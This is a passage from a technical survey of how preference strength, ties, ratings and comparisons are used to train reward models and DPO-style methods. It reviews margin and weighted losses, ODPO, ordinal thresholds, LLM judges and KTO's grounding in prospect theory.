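Both versions gained about half a point overall, with the largest gains on the clearest pairs. The margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, and larger margins did this more. This could affect later training with PPO, which can be sensitive to changes in how the rewards are distributed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for the next generation because it helped less as the dataset grew.

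Weights have stayed in use longer than margins. Wang and colleagues found that weights produced a better reward model, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models trained with the same weighted loss.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put a margin into DPO and call the method ODPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)] - \delta\big)\Big].$$

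They derive it by adding random noise to $\beta$ times each response's implied reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability that the chosen response has the higher noisy value is the Bradley-Terry probability. The probability that its value is higher by more than $\delta$ is $\sigma(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)] - \delta)$, which ODPO maximizes.

The offset $\delta$ is usually the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' ratings. For "A over D", rated 7 and 1, it is $\log 6$, or about 1.8. For "A over B", rated 7 and 6, it is zero, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. A difference of less than one point gives a negative offset, so the preferred response needs a smaller lead than under DPO. The units of the rating scale therefore affect training, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the right scaling may depend on the task.

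In two of their experiments, a classifier scored the responses, and they looked for the training runs that no other run beat on both score and closeness to the reference model. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to be less toxic, DPO hardly reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. In both experiments, the classifier that supplied the offsets also graded the results, so ODPO received exact information about the quantity it was tested on.

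The third experiment took preference strengths from human annotators, who had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a 7-point scale. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above half. This was the weakest result of the three experiments, all of which used models from 2021 or earlier.

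### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, because the chances that the first response wins and that the second wins add up to one. Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 adds a parameter $\lambda \ge 1$ that controls how common ties are. If $g$ is now the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$, then

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(g - \log\lambda), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g-\log\lambda) - \sigma(-g-\log\lambda).$$

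With $\lambda = 2$, two equally good responses tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time. When their scores differ by 3, the chance of a tie falls to 7%. The loss for a tied pair is $-\log p(\text{tie})$, which is lowest when the scores are equal.

The margin loss uses the same formula for a win, with $\delta = \log\lambda$, but has no term for a tie. If two responses have equal scores and the margin is 1, each wins with a probability of 27%, and the remaining 46% is the probability of a tie.

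In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues object to discarding ties but advise against this model. The model adds a parameter to tune, and several more if annotators use five grades, and a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will call two responses equal. They instead give ties a soft label of 0.5, which counts half a choice for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did.

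To test this, they trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties while keeping the total fixed. With Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 93.6% without ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the best result was 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied, compared with 83.2% without ties. With Llama 3.2 1B, the RewardBench results showed no clear pattern. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

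The ties had a larger effect on the size of the gaps. Without them, Gemma's loss on held-out pairs was 6.5, far worse than the 0.69 it would get from giving every pair even odds. When ties made up half the data, the loss was 0.58. A model trained only on wins and losses can become much too confident even when it puts responses in the right order.

### Why finer grades reduce noise

Liu and colleagues also give a statistical reason to collect grades. They turn each grade into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as a soft label. They need only one assumption:

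$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption requires the average grade for a pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. It is named after a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Plain choices, counted as 0 or 1, satisfy the assumption if the annotators are a random sample of the population.

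Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If annotators must choose one, the label is 1 (for A) in 80% of cases and 0 (for B) in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also call a tie, the labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance drops to 0.06. With grades of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the labels could be 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest, with a variance of 0.01.

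The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends only on the average label. All three kinds of feedback therefore lead to the same reward model if data are unlimited. With limited data, grades contain less random variation for the model to overfit. Liu and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a class of models can fit pure noise, is never larger with grades than with plain choices, for reward models and for DPO.

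If grades help mainly by reducing the amount of data needed, they should help less as datasets grow. That fits Meta's experience with Llama 3 and the narrowing gap between DPO and ODPO on toxicity, although neither case involved soft labels.

In the main experiment, a 27-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the population. It supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five grades from those probabilities. Two small reward models trained on each kind of label, five times each, with these average accuracies on RewardBench:

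| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were half a point or less. The grades were simulated to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment confirms that less noisy labels help but doesn't show that people's grades are less noisy in this way.

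There is reason to doubt that soft labels match, on average, the share of people who prefer a response. In Whitfill and Slocum's typo example, nearly everyone prefers the corrected response, but most would call it only slightly better, so the soft label would be 0.75 when the true share is close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators who followed this instruction would satisfy the assumption if their predictions were right on average, but they would be reporting how widely a preference is shared rather than how strong it is.

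### Learning the boundaries between grades

Developers pick the margins, weights and probabilities in these losses by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nothing in the data determines whether "much better" should count two or three times as much as "slightly better". They propose a remedy based on ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

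They assume that the annotator perceives the gap between two responses with some random error, and picks a grade according to the interval in which the perceived gap falls. The boundaries between the intervals, called thresholds, are parameters that the reward model learns along with its scores. If a grade covers the interval from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$p(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - g) - \sigma(a - g),$$

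and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for when the second response is better. A perceived gap between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "slightly better", one between 1.5 and 3 is "better", and anything above 3 is "much better". For a label between thresholds $a$ and $b$, the push on the pair is $\sigma(a-g)+\sigma(b-g)-1$, which is zero when the gap $g$ is halfway between them. A "slightly better" label therefore has a target gap of 1. At a gap of 3, its push is −0.74, which brings the scores closer together, whereas a margin of 1 would still push them apart.

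The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(g-3)$, which is a margin loss. Under this model, Meta's margin loss was the right kind for "significantly better", but for weaker grades it lacked the upper limit that the grade implies. With a single positive threshold, the method reduces to Rao and Kupper's model of ties, with $\lambda$ learned from the data.

If every training pair falls in the correct interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds. The penalty's strength affects the size of every score gap, but it still has to be chosen by hand. They chose it by a search, and the best value varied with the model and dataset.

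They trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human comparisons with grades from −3 to 3. They tested three versions of their method. The symmetric version gives positive and negative grades mirrored thresholds, the asymmetric version learns each threshold separately, and the all-threshold version adds a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the accuracies on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar test, were:

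| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best result out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but its lead over the nearest rival was less than 2 points on each benchmark, and each combination was trained only once. The other two versions did no better than a hand-picked weight. These comparisons leave out the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which appears only in a separate analysis of one Llama model. In that analysis, the Bradley-Terry loss made 433 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and the symmetric version made 282.

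In the same analysis, the average gap on misjudged pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's mistakes are less confident. But some of the drop must come from the penalty, which keeps all scores small. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by eight would shrink this gap about as much without changing any rankings.

The model can predict the grades themselves, which is a better sign that it learned strength. On 448 test pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. They fitted those thresholds on the models' own training pairs, where an overfitted model's gaps are larger than on new pairs, so the comparison may understate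 how well the other methods work.

### Do grades mean the same thing to everyone?

All these losses treat a grade as the same amount of preference, whoever gives it. Suppose one annotator tends to say "much better" where another says "slightly better" for the same difference. If those grades have weights of 3 and 1, the first annotator's judgements count three times as much in training. With shared thresholds, the model places the boundaries somewhere between the two annotators' habits and treats their disagreement as random error.

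On average, stronger grades go with clearer differences. Even the Llama 2 reward model trained without a margin agreed with annotators on 79.1% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5% of the weakest ones, and annotators also agreed more with one another on pairs with stronger grades. These results don't show that the steps between grades are equal or that all annotators use the grades alike.

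Wang and colleagues measured agreement in a dataset where most pairs had three to five annotators. The annotators graded from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw grades was 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those differed by more than two points, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average grade rounded to zero, raised it to 0.88. Averaging several people's grades reduces the influence of any one person's habits. But selecting the grades that agree raises agreement automatically, and it can remove an annotator who just uses the scale differently.

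Afsharrad and colleagues tested how errors in the grades affect their method. They moved between 25% and 100% of the training grades up or down by one step, and RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. They describe this as a test of annotators who consistently misjudge strength. However, they chose the direction of each move at random, so the errors largely cancel out, while a consistently generous annotator's errors would not. A one-step move also can't reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie. If accuracy barely changes when every grade moves by one step, the exact grade may contribute little to this kind of accuracy. Replacing half of the grades with random ones, which does reverse many preferences, lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

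None of these experiments uses separate thresholds for each annotator, although that would address the objection most directly. Whitfill and Slocum's correction for annotators who name larger sums of money serves a similar purpose.

Taking preference strengths from a model avoids disagreement between annotators. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes work by Lee and colleagues that used preference probabilities as soft labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting margins from a reward model's confidence, to save the cost of human grading. But if that reward model learned from plain choices, Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies to its margins too, and the model could give a corrected typo a larger margin than a corrected medical error.

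Such strengths can still make training more efficient. Liu and colleagues found that their small models learned more from the large model's exact probabilities than from choices drawn at random from those probabilities, so the gain came from removing noise. They also point out that a model's probabilities are usually biased toward the labels it was trained on, which can offset the gain. The evidence therefore supports using a reward model's gaps to learn people's choices from less data, but it gives no reason to think that those gaps measure how much a better response matters to people.

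## Do ratings and comparisons agree, and which trains the better model?

A developer who wants to know both the order of responses and the gaps between them could collect ratings, then convert them to preference pairs when a method such as DPO needs pairs. This works only if ratings put responses in the same order as direct comparisons would. Two studies collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses and got very different results.

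### How often the two disagree

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, respond to a mix of instructions. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs and could call them equal. GPT-3.5 also did both tasks. The researchers converted the ratings to pairwise verdicts and checked them against the direct comparisons on 500 pairs for people and about 42,000 for GPT-3.5. The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5 (the paper's introduction swaps the two figures).

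| Ratings and comparisons gave | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three quarters of the disagreement among people and 85% of GPT-3.5's. Many of these ties come from the rating scale. About 80% of responses received more than 4 points, so most ratings fell on the top three steps, and 41% of the human pairs tied. In direct comparisons, GPT-3.5 was instructed to choose one of the two responses, and the researchers recorded a tie when its choice changed with the order of the responses. This happened in 47% of pairs.

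Even when neither the ratings nor the comparison produced a tie, they favored opposite responses in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Overall agreement was close to chance, which would be 33% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5 if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but had the same shares of wins and ties.

People also disagree when they do the same task, so the form of the feedback isn't necessarily to blame. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same count, the converted ratings agree with the comparisons 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the second uses the combined verdicts of several people on both sides, which should agree more often. Still, much of the human inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement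 over close calls, since the two responses' ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points when the two methods gave opposite preferences and 1.58 points when they gave the same one.

Another test suggests that it matters whether annotators see one response or two. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both responses shown together, on the same scale from 1 to 7. The verdicts from these ratings differed from those of the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets were numerical, so the use of numbers can't explain the difference.

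The workers' explanations give some idea of what changes. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling". Both responses broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred a long story about two people sharing an orange, and one of them found the other response boring. Workers who saw the responses one at a time gave the story a 2 and the other response a 4, mainly because the story broke more rules.

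Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference. Its annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then graded how strongly they preferred one response to the other. After the researchers removed outlying grades, the gap between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The gap was 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of strong preferences, and most often 1 point for slight preferences.

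The two designs bias the measured agreement in opposite directions. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each task, so differences between people count as differences between methods. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators compared two responses just after rating both, so they had good reason to make their comparisons match their ratings.

When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale. But some of these preferences may be artificial. Annotators couldn't record a tie, and under the guidelines they had to favour the shorter response if the two were otherwise equal. The researchers also averaged only the three most similar grades. If annotators who saw no difference picked one response at random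 as "slightly better", this procedure would produce a preference for 25% of pairs with three annotators and 62.5% of pairs with four. The results of training on the comparisons are better evidence that they add something to the ratings.

### Which kind trains the better model

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses that Alpaca wrote to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, again by both methods. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

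| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. A reward model learns the qualities that annotators respond to under one method, and evaluation by that method favours the same qualities. Only the first row of the table supports this conclusion. The lead of 0.7 points in the second row could easily be chance, because a win rate over 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points.

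The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. With a smaller reward model, RoBERTa-Large, training on ratings gave a win rate of 47.7% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, compared with 42.0% for training on comparisons. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers, training on ratings gave 43.9% and training on comparisons gave 47.3%. But GPT-3.5 also supplied the training feedback, so any bias it has when rating or comparing would affect these figures.

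The researchers also converted the ratings to pairs, discarded the 57% that tied, and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored 46% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers and 45% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The model trained on the original ratings scored 47.7% and 43.9%, so conversion made little measurable difference. This also rules out the loss function as the cause of the pattern, because the same pairwise loss gave quite different results on converted ratings and on real comparisons.

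Wang and colleagues ran a similar contest with a much stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and annotators hired through Scale AI. They trained a regression model on the helpfulness ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons, with the grades left out, used as margins or used as weights. They also tried training on the ratings first and the comparisons second. RewardBench accuracies were:

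| Training | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression on the ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, as good as any model trained only on comparisons. Given the finding of Bansal and colleagues, one would expect models trained on comparisons to do better, because RewardBench itself consists of comparisons. The amounts of training data were not quite equal, since filtering left 6,766 pairs, while the ratings covered two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

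Combining the two kinds of feedback worked better than either alone. The best combined model reached 94.1% on RewardBench after a further step called ExPO, which extends the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model by about half. The differences are small, though, and a test of this size has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also reported the best score among several saved versions of each model, which favours lucky results.

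The second stage needs real comparisons. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with pairs converted from the ratings, the model scored 92.9%, no better than the regression model it started from. The comparisons therefore contained information missing from the ratings, even though the same annotators gave both within minutes of each other.

DPO also did better with real comparisons than with ratings converted into comparisons. The table shows results on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which compare answers, and on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10.

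| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| DPO on converted ratings | 47.7 | 32.6 | 8.61 |
| DPO on comparisons | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 |

Training on real comparisons led by 5 and 8 points on the tests that compare answers, but the two kinds of training were nearly equal on MT-Bench, which rates answers. This at least partly fits the pattern that Bansal and colleagues describe. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would conclude that conversion does no harm. The researchers also cleaned the datasets differently, so the gap may not come entirely from the form of the feedback.

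Using the grades made no visible difference to DPO. On Arena Hard, plain DPO scored 52.8, DPO with margins 52.6 and DPO with weights 52.9, each with a 95% confidence interval of nearly 3 points either way. All three scored below the starting model. The training method mattered far more. When Wang and colleagues used their best reward model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on newly written responses, the score rose to 85.0. Some of that gain may reflect length, because the answers also became about a quarter longer and Arena Hard doesn't correct for this. But the model also reached 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length.

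### Do people rate or compare more reliably?

Older studies give evidence for both sides. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, people agreed about as much when rating as when comparing, but selecting the data could favour either method. Keeping only the most self-consistent people raised Krippendorff's alpha to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Dropping the translations that people disagreed on most, while keeping at least 70% of the translations, gave 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* reports that ratings proved more reliable in this study, citing the alphas of 0.51 and 0.39. Those figures come from eight raters and five comparers selected for consistency, so they don't show that ratings are more reliable in general.

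Students who rated translations also reported difficulty weighing one type of error against another and scoring a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Those who compared translations said they struggled when the two were similar, or bad in similar ways.

Ratings also trained the better reward model in this study, and human reliability doesn't seem to be the reason. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated feedback, computed by checking each translation against a correct one. Ratings again did better, by 0.4 BLEU points, about the same lead as with human feedback. The advantage seems to come from the extra information in a rating, or from how easily a small model can learn it.

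Shah and colleagues had found fewer errors in comparisons than in scores. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) then tested whether direct comparisons and converted scores from six of the tasks could come from the same distribution. They measured how far the two sets of choices differed, then shuffled the choices between the sets many times to see how often chance would produce so large a difference. The p-value was 0.003, so people seem to compare differently from how they score. The test doesn't show which method is more accurate.

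Because a single comparison contains less information than a score, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values of all the items from the answers of five workers at a time. They rescaled the estimates and measured their squared error and their rank correlation with the true order:

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
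|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons gave the better order every time. They also gave a much smaller error for distances, the task on which scores had produced the most extra mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that scores did better on spelling, but the two methods' errors differed by only 0.008, while errors varied by more than 0.1 between groups of workers.

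They also have a theoretical result on when comparing is better. Suppose each of $d$ items has a true value between $-B$ and $B$, and annotators give $n$ answers in total. If scores have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the best possible method has an expected squared error per item of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

With comparisons, where an error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ affects the perceived difference between two items, the expected squared error lies between

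$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the chance that it loses. It is at most 0.25, and it shrinks when annotators can almost always tell the two apart, because a comparison whose outcome is certain gives no information about the size of the difference.

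All the formulas contain the factor $d/n$, so once there is enough data, collecting more doesn't change which method is better. That depends on how noisy each method is. The upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower bound, so in most real cases the formulas can't determine which method is better, and developers still need a small trial.

### AI judges that score and AI judges that compare

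Developers now often use a language model instead of a person to judge responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but the correlation fell to 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. GPT-5's scores were to some extent useful for identifying which prompts had received good answers, but worse for identifying the best of four answers to the same prompt.

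Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the possible gain over a random pick. If random picks averaged 50 points and perfect picks 60, GPT-5's picks would average 52.1. One reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5's scores had tied on 59.8% of these pairs, but its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. The share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The reference scores differed on most of the pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties. On these 3,662 pairs, direct comparison nearly always gave a preference, and it was right 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the overall result look better than it would be on ordinary pairs.

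In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that judges were easier to sway when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. The researchers used four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. They recorded which response a judge preferred, then rewrote the other to be more confident, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting changed the preference in about 35% of cases with comparison and 9% with separate scoring.

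In another experiment, judges assessed only whether two responses followed the formatting instructions in the prompt. Both responses followed all of them, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but comparisons produced ties in only 2% to 7%.

The two studies are compatible, because a comparison makes small differences count, whether they are real or superficial. A tie is correct when two responses are equally good, but it misses a real difference when one is better. The low rate of changed verdicts for scores is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never change its verdict. Landesberg, however, took the reference scores as given. If they also reward a confident style, GPT-5's comparisons would look more accurate than they are.

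The models in both studies received instructions but no special training as judges. Wang and colleagues trained judges on their human comparisons and got the opposite result. A model that read two responses together and named the better one reached 90.0% on RewardBench, or 88.1% if it also wrote an explanation. Bradley-Terry models, which score each response separately, reached up to 92.7% when trained on the same comparisons. A reward model therefore needn't use feedback in the form people gave it.

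### Cost

In the tasks that Shah and colleagues tested, workers who compared items took between 27% and 73% as long as workers who scored the same items. Comparing required half as many answers, because each comparison covered two items. For advertising taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot, this works out to about 50 seconds per comparison and 34 seconds per score. Comparing therefore takes less time if each response needs to appear only once, but it can take more if each response has to be compared with several others.

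That difference grows with the number of responses. Five responses need five ratings but form ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, running each comparison in both orders to reduce the effect of position. At those prices, judging five responses to one prompt cost about 3 cents with ratings and 13 cents with all ten comparisons. Prices have changed since 2023, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of responses. *SCAN* (2025), an evaluation method for language models, uses separate scores for this reason, although its developers accept that comparisons are usually more reliable.

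A developer doesn't have to compare every pair. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes a scheme for judging search results that needs fewer than seven comparisons per document, regardless of the number of documents. But comparisons still add expense, and they did not always help in Landesberg's stricter tests, where GPT-5 chose among four responses on a limited budget.

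### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if the same number means the same quality for every prompt and every annotator. Comparisons can't provide calibrated scores, which matter whenever someone has to judge a response on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models grade students' mathematical solutions, names grading by a fixed scheme and giving students feedback as such cases.

People's ratings aren't automatically calibrated either. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people gave a large share of the responses a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 did so for fewer than 5%. A developer who mixed the two sets of ratings without adjusting them would treat GPT-3.5's smaller share of 7s as evidence of worse responses. Kreutzer and colleagues could correct for such differences by standardizing each person's ratings, but only because each person had rated many translations.

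Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues' regression model mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings it learned from, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful at all. A developer can therefore use it to keep only training examples above a chosen level of quality. The combined model started from this regression model, but after training on comparisons, its scores on RewardBench's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. It became better at predicting which of two responses people prefer, but its scores no longer show whether either response is good.

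## How does KTO learn from single responses marked good or bad?

DPO can't train on single responses marked good or bad, because its loss needs the difference between the implied rewards of two responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, instead compares each response with a baseline. This baseline, called the reference point, comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses. KTO remains in use; *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on its loss to train models that write code.

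### The value function in prospect theory

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they already have. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes this with a value function, in which an outcome at distance $d$ from the reference point has value $d^{\alpha}$ if it is a gain and $-\lambda\,d^{\alpha}$ if it is a loss.

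When the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar matters less the further the outcome already is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers from the choices 25 graduate students made between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of 58, a gain of $200 has a value of 106, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129. In one problem, the typical student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found slightly lower loss aversion, with a mean of 1.96 across 607 estimates from 150 articles.

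### From money to responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues change the value function in three ways. First, they replace money with the implied reward $h_\theta(x,y)$. An implied reward of 2 means that the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the response. This substitution is a large leap, because readers never see a response's probability. The researchers acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

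Second, KTO replaces the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The power function's slope is infinite at the reference point, where every response starts. The logistic curve is also steepest there, but it flattens far more in both directions, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. Moving from 1 unit to 100 units away from the reference point reduces the power function's slope by about 42%, but makes KTO's slope about 5,500 times smaller when $\beta = 0.1$. KTO's near-total insensitivity to extreme cases therefore comes from the choice of curve, not from measurements of people.

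Third, KTO replaces $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for good (desirable) responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad (undesirable) ones. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so a good response keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its implied reward is below the reference point. The two schemes match only if training moves all good responses above the reference point and all bad ones below it.

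With these changes, and with $z_0$ as the reference point, the value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(x,y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,} \end{cases}$$

and training minimizes the KTO loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

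where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from being negative. The loss falls as good responses rise above the reference point and bad responses sink below it, and no term requires a second response to the same prompt.

Prospect theory also accounts for people's tendency to overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this out of KTO because people don't see the full range of responses a model could give. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it to KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. They limit how far the probability ratio of any one token can move the loss, and they repeatedly update the reference model to a recent version of the policy. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which they justify on the grounds that people's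 standards change as the model changes. They acknowledge that prospect theory may not apply to text.

### Human-aware losses

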